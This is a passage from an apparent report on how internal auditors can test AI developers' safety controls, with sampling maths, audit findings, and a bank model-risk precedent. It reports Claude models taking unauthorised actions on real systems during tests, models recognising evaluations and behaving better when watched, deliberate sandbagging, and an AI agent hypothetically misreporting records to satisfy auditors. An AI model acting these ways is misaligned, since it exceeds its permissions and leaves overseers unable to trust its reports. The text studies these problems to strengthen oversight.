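Anthropic had several such events in the summer of 2026. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap the same month. These events alone could have used up most of a year's rapid reviews.

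Anthropic brought in METR to investigate the first three incidents, initially for eight weeks, and gave it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Internal auditors could check whether the company's other test environments had the same fault, and return some months later to see whether the repairs still worked. They would not need to repeat METR's investigation.

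The incidents also led the company to raise its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low" in August. If auditors had given the subject little time in January because of the lower rating, they would then have had reason to ask the board to change the plan.

Even a rapid review may be too slow for some decisions. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, and began restoring it on 1 July. A six-week review that started on the day of the suspension would have been less than half finished by then. Before access resumed, the auditors could still have told the board which repairs they had and had not checked.

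## Testing whether safety controls are well designed and work

A safety control can fail because its rule would not prevent the harm even if everyone followed it, or because people do not follow a good rule. Auditors test for these failures separately. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its purpose when people carry it out as specified, and operating effectiveness if people did carry it out that way over a period.

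The distinction between a control's design and its operation comes from financial auditing. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard American accounting firms follow when examining a company's financial controls, requires whoever performs a control to have the authority and competence to do it properly. An executive who signs off on biology results on time but doesn't understand them has not performed the control properly.

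A control can be well designed but fail in operation, or the reverse. For example, two developers might both require an executive to sign off on a new model before anyone uses it. At the first, the rule covers every employee and automated agent, but engineers in a hurry switch on two models without waiting for approval, so the control fails in operation. At the second, all the signatures are on time, but the rule mentions only employees, and agents have been running unsigned models every night. An auditor who only compared dates would miss this design flaw.

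The 2017 Equifax breach was a failure of operation. Company policy required staff to patch critical software vulnerabilities within 48 hours. In March, Equifax's security team forwarded several hundred employees a public warning about such a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. Nobody patched the site where consumers disputed their credit records, and attackers got in through it in May. The House Oversight Committee reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and concluded in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* that the breach was entirely preventable. It found an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and carrying it out, which it blamed partly on unclear lines of authority.

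According to a 2019 US Senate subcommittee report, a 2015 internal audit at Equifax found more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities, but the company did no follow-up audit before its data breach.

### An audit of the sign-off rule

Suppose the audit committee approves an audit of the sign-off rule at the developer whose access logs show eleven new models in a year. The auditors first set an objective, to establish whether any person or automated agent used a new model before the executive had approved its results. They then need criteria to judge against, and the obvious one is the rule itself, but its wording may be too vague to test. For example, it may be unclear whether an approved model counts as new after the training team fine-tunes it (trains it a little further).

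*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers can turn a developer's promises into things they can check. In its hypothetical example, the aim is to keep a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The paper breaks this aim into five controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as a quarterly review of the threats and two named people who monitor the safety case. These controls make the audit easier, but a developer could meet all five and still have an inaccurate safety case.

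Some promises cannot be tested because they are worded so that the company cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 commitment by Anthropic that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Auditors should report a promise like this as a design weakness instead of marking it as kept.

Next, the auditors do a walkthrough. They follow one model from the end of training to its first use, using the same forms and systems as the staff, and ask at each step what people think the rule requires. They learn two things that the written procedure leaves out. An engineer switches on access by hand after getting an email from the executive's office, and the software doesn't prevent this from happening earlier. The training team also sometimes keeps fine-tuning after the evaluations, so the model that people use may not be the one that the evaluators tested. The auditors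 identify both as design weaknesses before they check any dates.

Auditors can test whether a control works by asking people, watching them work, inspecting records or performing the control again themselves. The PCAOB lists these methods in order of how much evidence they usually produce, from least to most, and does not consider asking alone sufficient.

When the auditors ask whether anyone used a model early, the head of training says no. They then watch an engineer handle an access request. The engineer waits for the signature, but most people follow procedures when an auditor is watching. The auditors learn more by inspecting the logs and signature dates, which show that one signature was late and another was missing.

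Finally, the auditors try the control themselves, which is called reperformance. Security staff set up a harmless dummy model without a signature, and an auditor tries to open it, first from an ordinary employee's account and then through an automated agent. The auditors can also rescore the raw transcripts of one evaluation and check whether they get the number that the executive saw. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the cryptographic fingerprints of the evaluated model and the model in use. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so the comparison would reveal any fine-tuning after the tests.

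### How many records to check

The auditors can check all eleven models. But suppose staff also made 3,000 requests for access to unreleased models, and each request should state a purpose within the limits the executive approved. Someone has to read each request to check its purpose, so the auditors check a random sample.

Say they want to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the requests break the rule. If exactly 5% did, each request they drew would have a 95% chance of being in order, and the chance that all *n* requests in the sample were in order would be 0.95 to the power *n*. The sample has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%. If the auditors find no failures, the general formula for the sample they need is:

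n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable failure rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditors round the answer up. For a 5% rate, ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4, so they need 59 requests.

| Tolerable failure rate | Sample needed at 95% confidence, with no failures found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure among the 59 would invalidate the conclusion. To allow for one failure at the same confidence and rate, auditors must plan a sample of 93.

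The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample. When it isn't, the auditors merely read more requests than they need to. With only 100 requests in total, for example, 45 would be enough instead of 59. Random selection matters far more, because 59 clean requests prove very little if the training team chose which ones the auditors read.

The formula also assumes that failures in the sample are independent. If auditors save time by taking all 59 requests from one day, the failures may not be independent, because a single faulty script could have mishandled all of that day's requests or none of them. The sample may then provide little more evidence than one request would.

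Checking all eleven models establishes what happened to those models, but it is weaker evidence of how reliable the process is. Even if all eleven signatures had been on time, a process that fails for nearly one model in four would produce eleven on-time signatures in a row about 5% of the time.

For catastrophic risks, even a very low failure rate may be too high. Suppose a developer's agents start a million sessions with unreleased models in a year. If auditors sampled 2,995 of them and found none that were unauthorised, almost 1,000 of the million could still be unauthorised, and one might be enough to leak the weights. To show a rate below one in a million, the auditors would need to check about three million sessions and find none unauthorised, but only a million took place.

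Adversaries cause a different problem because they look for an unguarded route to the model rather than choosing one at random, and they may then use it repeatedly. When contractors' chats with Anthropic's models were running without bioweapon filters, a sample of ordinary customers' chats could have shown no problem. To test controls against adversaries, auditors should therefore list every route to the model and test each one, putting the most effort into those that look weakest. The PCAOB likewise advises auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make the tests less predictable.

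### Writing up the finding

American government auditors have to work out the criteria, condition, cause and effect of a finding where these are relevant, under GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* explains the terms. The criterion is what should happen, the condition is what the auditors found, the cause explains the difference, and the effect is the actual or potential consequence. For the sign-off rule, the write-up might look like this:

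| Element | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | No person or automated agent may use a new model before the named executive has approved its dangerous-capability results. |
| Condition | Staff used two of eleven models without approval. One got its approval four days late. The other, a fine-tuned version of an approved model, never got it. |
| Cause | Engineers can switch on access without a signature. The rule does not define "new model". Nobody can sign when the executive is away. |
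| Consequence | Staff could have used a model with dangerous capabilities before anyone had decided what safeguards it needed. |
| Action | Make the software block unsigned models, define "new model" and appoint a deputy. |
| Owner and deadline | Head of research infrastructure, 31 March. |
| Follow-up | In June, auditors try to open an unsigned dummy model and check every model that staff have used since the repair. |

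The cause deserves the most work. If the auditors had written only that engineers ignored the rule, management would probably have sent everyone a reminder, and the next engineer in a hurry could have done the same.

Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably have gone wrong, even if management objects that no harm resulted. The standard also allows an effective control to fail occasionally. That is reasonable for invoices, where a small error costs little, but a developer should not apply the same tolerance to a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

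The auditors should not close the finding just because its owner reports that the work is finished. Gomez and colleagues expect auditors to obtain evidence of the repair. They also show how such evidence can be lost, using a hypothetical finding in which a company's normal retention rules had deleted important parts of its incident logs before anyone investigated. If the auditors plan to return in June, they should make sure in March that the company will keep its access logs until then.

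### What auditors can conclude without full access

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, and Gomez and colleagues apply the same categories to internal audit. Auditors testing the sign-off rule need each category to answer a different question, so the questions they can't answer depend on which information the company withholds.

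| Kind of evidence | Examples | What the auditors cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, the safety framework | Who had the authority to sign |
| Procedural | Written procedures, approval emails, request tickets | Whether the steps behind the rule would work if staff followed them |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow those steps or work around them |
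| Technical | Access logs, evaluation results, the model itself | Whether eleven is the full number of models, and whether the results justified the signatures |

A developer has little reason to refuse structural information, much of which is already public. Operational information is more sensitive, but without it auditors can judge only how the controls are designed, not whether they work. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual practice found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Even with full access to staff messages, auditors may miss awkward discussions, because employees who know that auditors read their messages may move those discussions elsewhere.

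Technical information is the hardest to share safely. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to access banking data that Capital One stored there. An auditor with a list of a developer's weak points could do similar damage.

This is a good reason to restrict and log the auditors' access, but not to refuse it. In a clean room, auditors can examine sensitive files on a monitored system with no outside network and no way to copy anything. A company can also limit how long they have access and how much they can request. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. Auditors checking the sign-off rule would not need to handle the weights, because the logs, fingerprints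 and evaluation results would be enough.

Reviewers with partial access can still reach a narrower conclusion. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of how OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR had only documents, but it could assess the method and recommend changes.

If a company restricts an external audit of its financial controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. Gomez and colleagues recommend that internal auditors whose work is restricted give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. Without the access logs, for example, the auditors could report on the models on the training team's list but would have to add that they could not tell whether the list was complete.

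### When the evaluations themselves mislead

Even with full access, auditors who find every signature in order still have to ask whether the evaluations behind them were any good.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes a method for a company's own staff to audit a single AI system before release. The five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Staff consider the system's purpose and possible harms, find out who built it and how, gather its documentation, test it, and then weigh the results against the company's ethical principles. Such an audit could find a serious flaw in a model that had received every required sign-off. But it would not show whether staff had waited for sign-off on the company's other models, because it examines one system, not how a control worked over a year. Internal auditors could use its testing stage to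 check a few of the evaluations behind the sign-offs.

Testing would help only if models behave in tests much as they do in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example of a model taking the test into account. In an evaluation by Apollo Research, Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was being tested and decided against misbehaving.

Later models recognised tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo, put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the awareness and rarer when they added it. This is stronger evidence than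 the rates alone because it suggests that some of the good behaviour was a response to the test.

An audit of procedures can catch part of this problem. Auditors can check whether the evaluators measured how often a model recognised the test, whether the executive saw the figure, and whether the company had decided in advance what to do if it was high. If a summary left out a recognition rate of 20%, an auditor could report that as a finding without any knowledge of machine learning. But the paperwork cannot show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need deeper access, including to the inner workings of models. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the argument applies equally to technical specialists on an internal audit team.

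Evaluations can also understate what a model can do, sometimes just because the testers did not try hard enough. If a model fails a hacking task in all ten attempts, the sampling formula shows that testers still cannot rule out a 25% success rate with 95% confidence, and a criminal can try more than ten times. Testers would need 59 straight failures to show, with the same confidence, that the success rate was below 5%.

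Auditors can often detect weak testing from the records. Suppose the product team gave the model 100 attempts and a full set of tools for a benchmark reported in the launch announcement, while the safety team gave it ten attempts and no tools. The safety result probably understates the model's abilities, and the auditors should ask for a second test under the product team's conditions.

Deliberate sandbagging is much harder to catch. The formula doesn't help, because a model that holds back on every attempt could fail a thousand times without revealing anything about its ability. The think tank IAPS notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, and that competition may push developers towards designs without human-readable reasoning. Auditors can check that the company saves the reasoning models produce during evaluations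 and that someone reads it. They can also warn the board if the company plans to give up this evidence without replacing it. But an audit of procedures will miss a model that holds back without showing any sign of it in its reasoning.

Auditors also need to know who or what produced the records they inspect. An AI agent might run an evaluation, summarise the results and fill in the form that goes to the executive. It could record a skipped step as completed, and a second agent that checks the form might accept it. Hobbhahn's examples concern tests, not audit records, but a model that reasons about how to satisfy a grader could plausibly write records to satisfy an auditor too.

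Procedural audits are better suited to detecting an agent's misreporting than to detecting sandbagging, because auditors can compare the agent's account with records it cannot change. Auditors should take access logs from a separate system and recalculate scores from the raw output. They could also plant a failed evaluation among the results to see whether the agent's summary mentions it. If the summary lists 200 test runs and the server log shows 140, auditors can report the discrepancy without first knowing why the summary was wrong.

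## The expertise needed to audit safety work

An auditor can count the test runs in a server log without knowing any machine learning, but judging whether, say, 140 runs were enough requires someone who understands how such tests work.

Auditors may take on only work they have, or can acquire, the skills to do, according to the IIA's *What new competencies are required by the updated Standards?* (2024). The chief audit executive must ensure that the team as a whole has the skills for its work, so members can specialise. A team with no machine-learning specialist could still examine an AI developer's safety work, but it would have to limit its conclusions to what its members can judge.

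### Checking the procedure, the method or the result

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The framework does not specify how many attempts the model should get. The evaluation team reports a score of 12%, and an executive approves the model without the stronger safeguards.

In a procedure check, the auditors establish whether the team ran the required tests on the right version of the model and whether the executive saw the score before signing. Any competent auditor with access to the records can do this. The check can show that the company followed its procedure, but a director reading quickly could mistake that for a finding that the model is below the threshold.

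In a method review, someone who knows how to build evaluations judges whether the test can support the decision. They might notice that the model had only one attempt at each task. If the model has a 12% chance of solving each task, ten attempts per task would raise its score to about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72). If it always solves the same 12% of the tasks and never the others, more attempts would not raise its score. The reviewer can conclude that the reported score does not show that the model is below the threshold, but cannot conclude that the model is above it.

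A specialist has to repeat the test to find out. Suppose the specialist gives the model ten attempts at each task and it solves 31%. The auditors can report that the model exceeds the threshold under conditions a criminal could easily create. If it solves 13% instead, they can report that extra attempts made little difference, but they can't rule out that a better tester would get a higher score from the model, or that the model was deliberately underperforming.

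The knowledge that auditors need also depends on what they are auditing:

| Subject | To check the procedure | To judge the method | To redo the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Which tests the framework requires | How tools, prompts and repeated attempts change a score | How to run the model and the test environment |
| Misuse classifier | Where the classifier should be running | Error rates, and how people disguise requests | How to write attacks that get past it |
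| Security of model weights | Who may have access, and what the logs record | How intruders move through a network | How to simulate a theft |
| Release decision | Who decides, and what they must see first | Whether the argument for release follows from the evidence | Does not apply, because the decision belongs to management |

Judging a misuse classifier takes some knowledge of statistics. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million messages are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 99 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. Only about one in a hundred blocked messages is dangerous, so an auditor who reads them may conclude that the classifier is poor. An auditor who reads a random sample of the messages that got through will almost certainly miss the one dangerous message. A specialist would try to get dangerous messages past the classifier. They would also ask who wrote the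 test messages behind the 99% figure, because a classifier that catches plain requests may miss the same requests in code or spread over several chats.

IT auditors know much, but not all, of what they need to audit the security of model weights. Suppose a company limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, so that a thief would need 20 days to copy a 2-terabyte model. An IT auditor can confirm that the limit works. A machine-learning engineer would add that a thief might first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with little loss of ability, and finish in five days.

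Auditing a release decision requires less machine learning expertise and more experience of how companies make decisions. The auditor has to notice when a summary leaves out the worst result, or when a safety meeting was held after the marketing team had announced the launch date. They also need enough technical knowledge, or a colleague who has it, to tell which omissions matter.

### Why skill and independence depend on each other

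Suppose a highly skilled auditor spots 90% of serious flaws but dares to report only 10% of those. The board would hear about 9% of the flaws. A less skilled but more independent auditor who spots half of the flaws and reports half of those would tell the board about 25%.

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea on company accounts in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies about the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the resources in the internal audit budget, and independence by comparing the audit committee's influence over the internal auditors with management's. The formal reporting line would have shown little difference between companies, because in earlier research 96% of chief internal auditors had agreed that they reported to the audit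 committee. Abbott and colleagues also considered whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for managers and whether an outside firm did much of the work.

Abbott and colleagues compared these answers with common measures of reporting quality, such as abnormal accruals. Abnormal accruals are the part of the gap between a company's profit and cash flow that its normal business does not explain, and large ones can be a sign of manipulated accounts. The effect of internal auditors' competence depended on their independence, and vice versa. Abbott and colleagues concluded that internal auditors need both to monitor financial reporting effectively. Earlier research had combined the two into a single score by adding them and found mixed results, possibly because high competence could then make up for low independence.

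The reasoning carries over to AI, since an auditor of dangerous-capability evaluations also has to notice a problem and be willing to report it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists both independence and competence among the things AI auditing depends on. The size of the effect may not carry over. Companies that pay for good auditors may also be more honest for other reasons, which a survey of a single year cannot fully rule out. Hourly cost would be a poor measure of competence at an AI developer, where a high salary might buy excellent machine learning skills but no audit experience. Researchers can compare the accounts of hundreds of companies, but there are only a few frontier developers and no agreed measure of how safe each one is.

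### How ready internal auditors are

The most direct figure on readiness comes from Optro's *Focus on the Future*, a survey of 213 internal audit leaders worldwide (AuditBoard, 2025). In it, 28% of leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro sells audit software and benefits if auditors feel unprepared, so the exact number deserves some caution. But most internal auditors work at companies that use AI rather than develop it, and they would presumably be even less confident about auditing bioweapon evaluations.

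Many audit teams also have less money for training or specialists. The IIA's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025. Only 45% considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient, down from 53% a year earlier, and the share reporting budget cuts rose from 11% to 19%. A frontier developer could pay more, but it would be recruiting from this profession.

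The *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (IIA, 2024), which the IIA updated in September 2024, covers governance, management and internal audit. Under governance, auditors look at the organisation's AI strategy and how the board oversees it. Under management, they look at policies, data, cybersecurity, staff training and how the first and second lines handle risk. The internal audit part explains how auditors can give advice and assurance on these areas, and a checklist helps them get started.

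A frontier developer could use much of this, including the advice to keep an inventory of every AI system and who is responsible for it. But the framework is mainly for organisations that use AI. In one example, a supplier will not explain what data it used to train an algorithm, and the organisation eventually moves to a more open supplier. A frontier developer that does not understand its own model cannot solve the problem by changing suppliers. IIA Spain's *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* has a similar focus, as its title indicates.

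The IIA's framework does not call for auditors to become AI experts. It says that training is scarce and suggests hiring outside help for tasks such as deciphering algorithms. It also says that internal auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance on AI, although the IIA's web page about the framework says it emphasises reasonable assurance. For a developer's safety work, limited assurance is the better starting point, at least until the audit team includes people who can judge methods.

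A developer cannot find qualified auditors simply by asking applicants for a certificate. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI system audits, found that over half of the documents it covered did not specify who the auditor should be. The review suggests that this reflects a lack of enforceable standards.

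### Training, secondment and hiring

A developer could teach experienced auditors machine learning. They would bring useful habits, such as asking for the original record when someone offers a summary, and they would have no safety work of their own to defend. After some months they could probably follow a specialist's review of an evaluation and ask good questions about it. They would be unlikely to learn enough to run a difficult hacking test themselves, and much of what they learned would soon be out of date.

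Teaching safety researchers to audit is probably faster than teaching auditors about AI safety, because researchers can learn to sample, assess evidence and write reports in months. They do not need a professional certificate, although Schuett notes that internal auditors typically have one. It will be harder to find researchers who want the job and did not design the tests they would audit.

Some researchers might agree to a one-year secondment to internal audit, which would keep the audit team's knowledge current. Gomez and colleagues consider clear cooling-off rules necessary in such cases, but the usual 12-month wait covers only work that the researchers did before they joined. The developer also needs a rule about the team a researcher will join next, because someone who will rejoin the evaluation team in June has a reason to audit it leniently in May. It could bar secondees from auditing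 their previous or next team, but at a small developer this might exclude nearly everyone.

Hiring outside specialists makes the most sense for skills that the auditors rarely need. An annual audit of biology tests might take 200 hours from someone who has worked with dangerous pathogens. A full-time auditor has 1,500 hours available a year, so a permanent biologist would spend most of that time on other subjects.

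A team of six might consist of three IT and security auditors, one governance auditor and two former evaluation researchers, with outside specialists for narrow subjects such as biology. The two researchers would be the hardest to recruit and the most important, because without them nobody on the team could tell which specialists to hire or whether the specialists' reports made sense.

### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced audit

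Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit function. An in-house function relies on the company's own employees. In a co-sourced function, an internal chief and core team bring in outside specialists for particular audits. An outsourced function gets most or all of its auditors from an outside firm. The table summarises their assessment, which is based on reasoning and examples from other industries.

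| Staffing | Independence | Technical depth | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Can be strong, but outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework | Good access to technical talent, less experience of running audits | Best, because sensitive material stays on the company's systems |
| Co-sourced | Outside experts add credibility to the most important audits | Best, because it combines inside knowledge with specialist skills | Depends on contracts and on what the specialists may see |
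| Outsourced | Looks strong, unless the firm also sells the company consultancy or software | Experienced in audit, but less familiar with the company's technology | Worst, because the company must share more or restrict the audit |

The professional standards apply in all three cases. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in Britain and Ireland, points out that the standards cover contractors as well as employees and that the chief audit executive is accountable for meeting them.

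Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, but they cite METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models as an example of how co-sourcing can limit what outside specialists see. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and directly inspected little of the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets, but specialists who cannot see the evidence can only judge the method, and a developer that restricts them this way would waste most of the skill it hired them for.

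Outside specialists can also make in-house auditors less independent. According to Abbott and colleagues, in-house auditors may worry that management will replace them with a large outside provider to save money. To reduce this fear, the audit committee should decide how much work goes to outsiders.

Despite these problems, co-sourcing looks like the best choice for a frontier developer. An in-house team of six is unlikely to cover biology, hacking, machine learning and corporate governance well, and a fully outsourced team would need access to too many secrets.

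### Experts who want to work for the company

Co-sourcing only works if the company can find specialists who don't depend on it. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model's evaluations already work for its developer, and others want to. A specialist on a three-month contract who hopes for a job offer has much the same reason to please management as an internal auditor who hopes for promotion. Former employees may still own shares in the company. A rival's staff would have fewer of these ties, but the company can hardly show them its unreleased models.

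An auditor's greater skill might not make up for reporting a smaller share of the flaws they find. Suppose a developer's auditor spots half of all flaws and reports half of those to the board. If the developer replaces that auditor with an expert who spots 90% of flaws but reports only a fifth of those, the board would hear about 18% of all flaws, down from 25%.

The objection is strongest when auditors need someone to repeat tests on a frontier model. It is much weaker for weight security, because banks and cloud companies employ many security specialists who don't particularly want to join an AI developer. University biologists can judge whether a biology test asks the right questions. For the remaining work, the developer could agree not to hire a specialist for two years after an audit, although some of the best candidates would refuse this condition.

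The chief audit executive can also personally write the conclusions, after requiring specialists to hand over all their raw results. That makes it harder for a specialist to soften bad news. But a specialist could still avoid trying the attack most likely to succeed, and an executive without technical knowledge might not notice. Giving two specialists the same task separately would reveal some of these omissions, at twice the cost.

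If the two disagree, someone has to decide what to tell the board. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that organisations preparing for audits define who has the authority to decide and how to handle disagreements. At a frontier developer, the audit committee should see both opinions whenever the disagreement could change a release decision.

### Auditors who use AI

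AI tools could reduce the need for scarce experts. A model can read code, rescore transcripts and explain an evaluation to an auditor who has never built one. Internal auditors already use AI, but less for gathering evidence than for planning and reporting. In a late 2025 IIA survey of 373 senior audit leaders in North America, 35% used it extensively for planning and 35% for reporting, compared with 19% for fieldwork. In the same survey, 83% expected their teams to use it more over the next year.

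Internal auditors are still working out how to use AI well in their own work. According to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), the IIA published a set of AI prompts in August 2026 that auditors can use for planning, testing and reporting. *Evolving Internal Audit Methodology in the Age of AI* (Shah, 2026) argues that audit methods designed for manual work are poorly suited to AI-assisted auditing.

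A human auditor would read a sample of 59 of the 3,000 requests for access to unreleased models, but an AI model could read them all. This removes the uncertainty from sampling, but the model will make mistakes. To measure them, the auditors could add fake requests that break the access rule and count how many the model flags. If it flagged all 59 of 59 fakes, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar violations. It might still miss kinds of violation that the auditors had not thought of.

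The most convenient tool for auditors at an AI developer is the company's own best model, which may be the model under audit. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss only 1%. But a model that checks an evaluation summary it wrote may miss the same errors again, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. The developer's engineers also run the system, so they may be able to read the auditors' questions and learn what the auditors suspect.

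Using a competitor's model would avoid some of these problems but could send confidential evidence to that competitor. The auditors could instead run another developer's openly available model on their own isolated computers. It would probably be less capable than the company's newest model and could share some of its weaknesses if the two had similar training data. For simple tasks such as comparing dates or counting test runs, an ordinary program is better than any AI model, because an auditor can read every line of it.

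Auditors can use the company's own model to flag possible problems, as long as they confirm each one in the original records. They cannot assume that unflagged records are free of problems, so a person would have to examine a random sample of them.

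## Bank model risk management as a precedent

Large banks also base decisions on technical estimates that few of their directors could check. A bank might use one formula to decide who gets a mortgage and another to estimate how much its traders could lose tomorrow. In 2011, US regulators advised banks to have different people build such a formula, check it, and audit how the building and checking are done. This separation of roles is probably the closest precedent for an internal audit of dangerous-capability evaluations.

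### Building, validating and auditing a risk model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

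The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into estimates. A model can be as simple as a formula and need not involve AI. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused. For example, a mortgage model might contain a coding error, or a bank might use a model that works well only for salaried borrowers to assess self-employed ones.

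Validation means checking that a risk model performs as expected. Validators examine whether the design makes sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They should not have built the model or have a stake in the result. The model's developers can do some of the checks, but someone independent must then review their work critically. If the validators find serious deficiencies, the bank should fix them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints.

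The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on trading profits has the wrong incentives, and even a highly competent validator achieves little if the traders can ignore the findings.

Internal auditors judge whether this arrangement works, without repeating the validation. They check that the bank's list of models is complete, that validation happened on time, and that the bank imposed suitable limits on models with known weaknesses. They also assess whether the validators were objective, skilled and senior enough. One sign that validators have influence is a record of cases in which their work led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. An auditor would want to know why if many reviews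 had led to no changes.

Auditors who have done some of the validation should not assess the overall framework. The IIA has published a practice guide for internal auditors who examine model risk management.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. In early 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, its London traders made a bet on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The bet, which the press called the "London Whale" because of its size, lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

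The bank limited the traders' risk with a measure called value-at-risk, or VaR. The limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. At 95% confidence, a VaR of $95 million means that the portfolio should lose more than that on only about 5 trading days in 100. On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed VaR over both limits, where it stayed for four days.

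The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million when they could have ordered the traders to reduce their positions. The email asking for their approval included a prediction that a new model would soon cut the investment office's VaR by 44%.

The traders had some reason to complain about the old model. Losses should have exceeded its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, told the subcommittee that they had not done so once in the previous year. The old model may well have overstated the risk, though a calm market might explain part of that result.

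However, Hagan had never designed a VaR model, and he worked with the traders whose risk it would measure. His supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, also wanted lower risk figures. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo had proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion. More than half of the cut would come from changing models.

The new model needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group. The group's reviewers saw that staff would calculate VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which they called "error prone", and asked for a plan and a date for automating the process. The investment office never gave a date or carried out the plan. The reviewers did little back-testing (comparing a model's past estimates with actual results) and did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. Meanwhile, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep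 the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The group approved the model on 30 January. The office's VaR for 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one.

Some of this drop probably came from a mistake. Hagan had to type data into several spreadsheets every trading day, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the formula should have given 2/5, or 40%, but it gave 2/10, or 20%. The bank's own task force concluded that this error had probably halved the measured volatility. The model also included a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved.

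The bank left the investment office's limit at $95 million, although it had considered lowering it to $70 million. Even the lower limit might not have helped, because the new model gave a VaR of $68 million on 6 April. The old model would have given $192 million, about twice the $95 million limit. The traders had used the extra room under the limit to expand their positions quickly. The net face value of their contracts rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. In May the bank went back to the old model.

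The bank had a warning from a second risk measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. It more than tripled in seven weeks, to $6.3 billion in late February. The investment office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The figure was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because it was a worst-case estimate, not a forecast. But the head of the bank's model risk group said the latest increase occurred because the traders had taken on $33 billion in new positions. The traders disputed this.

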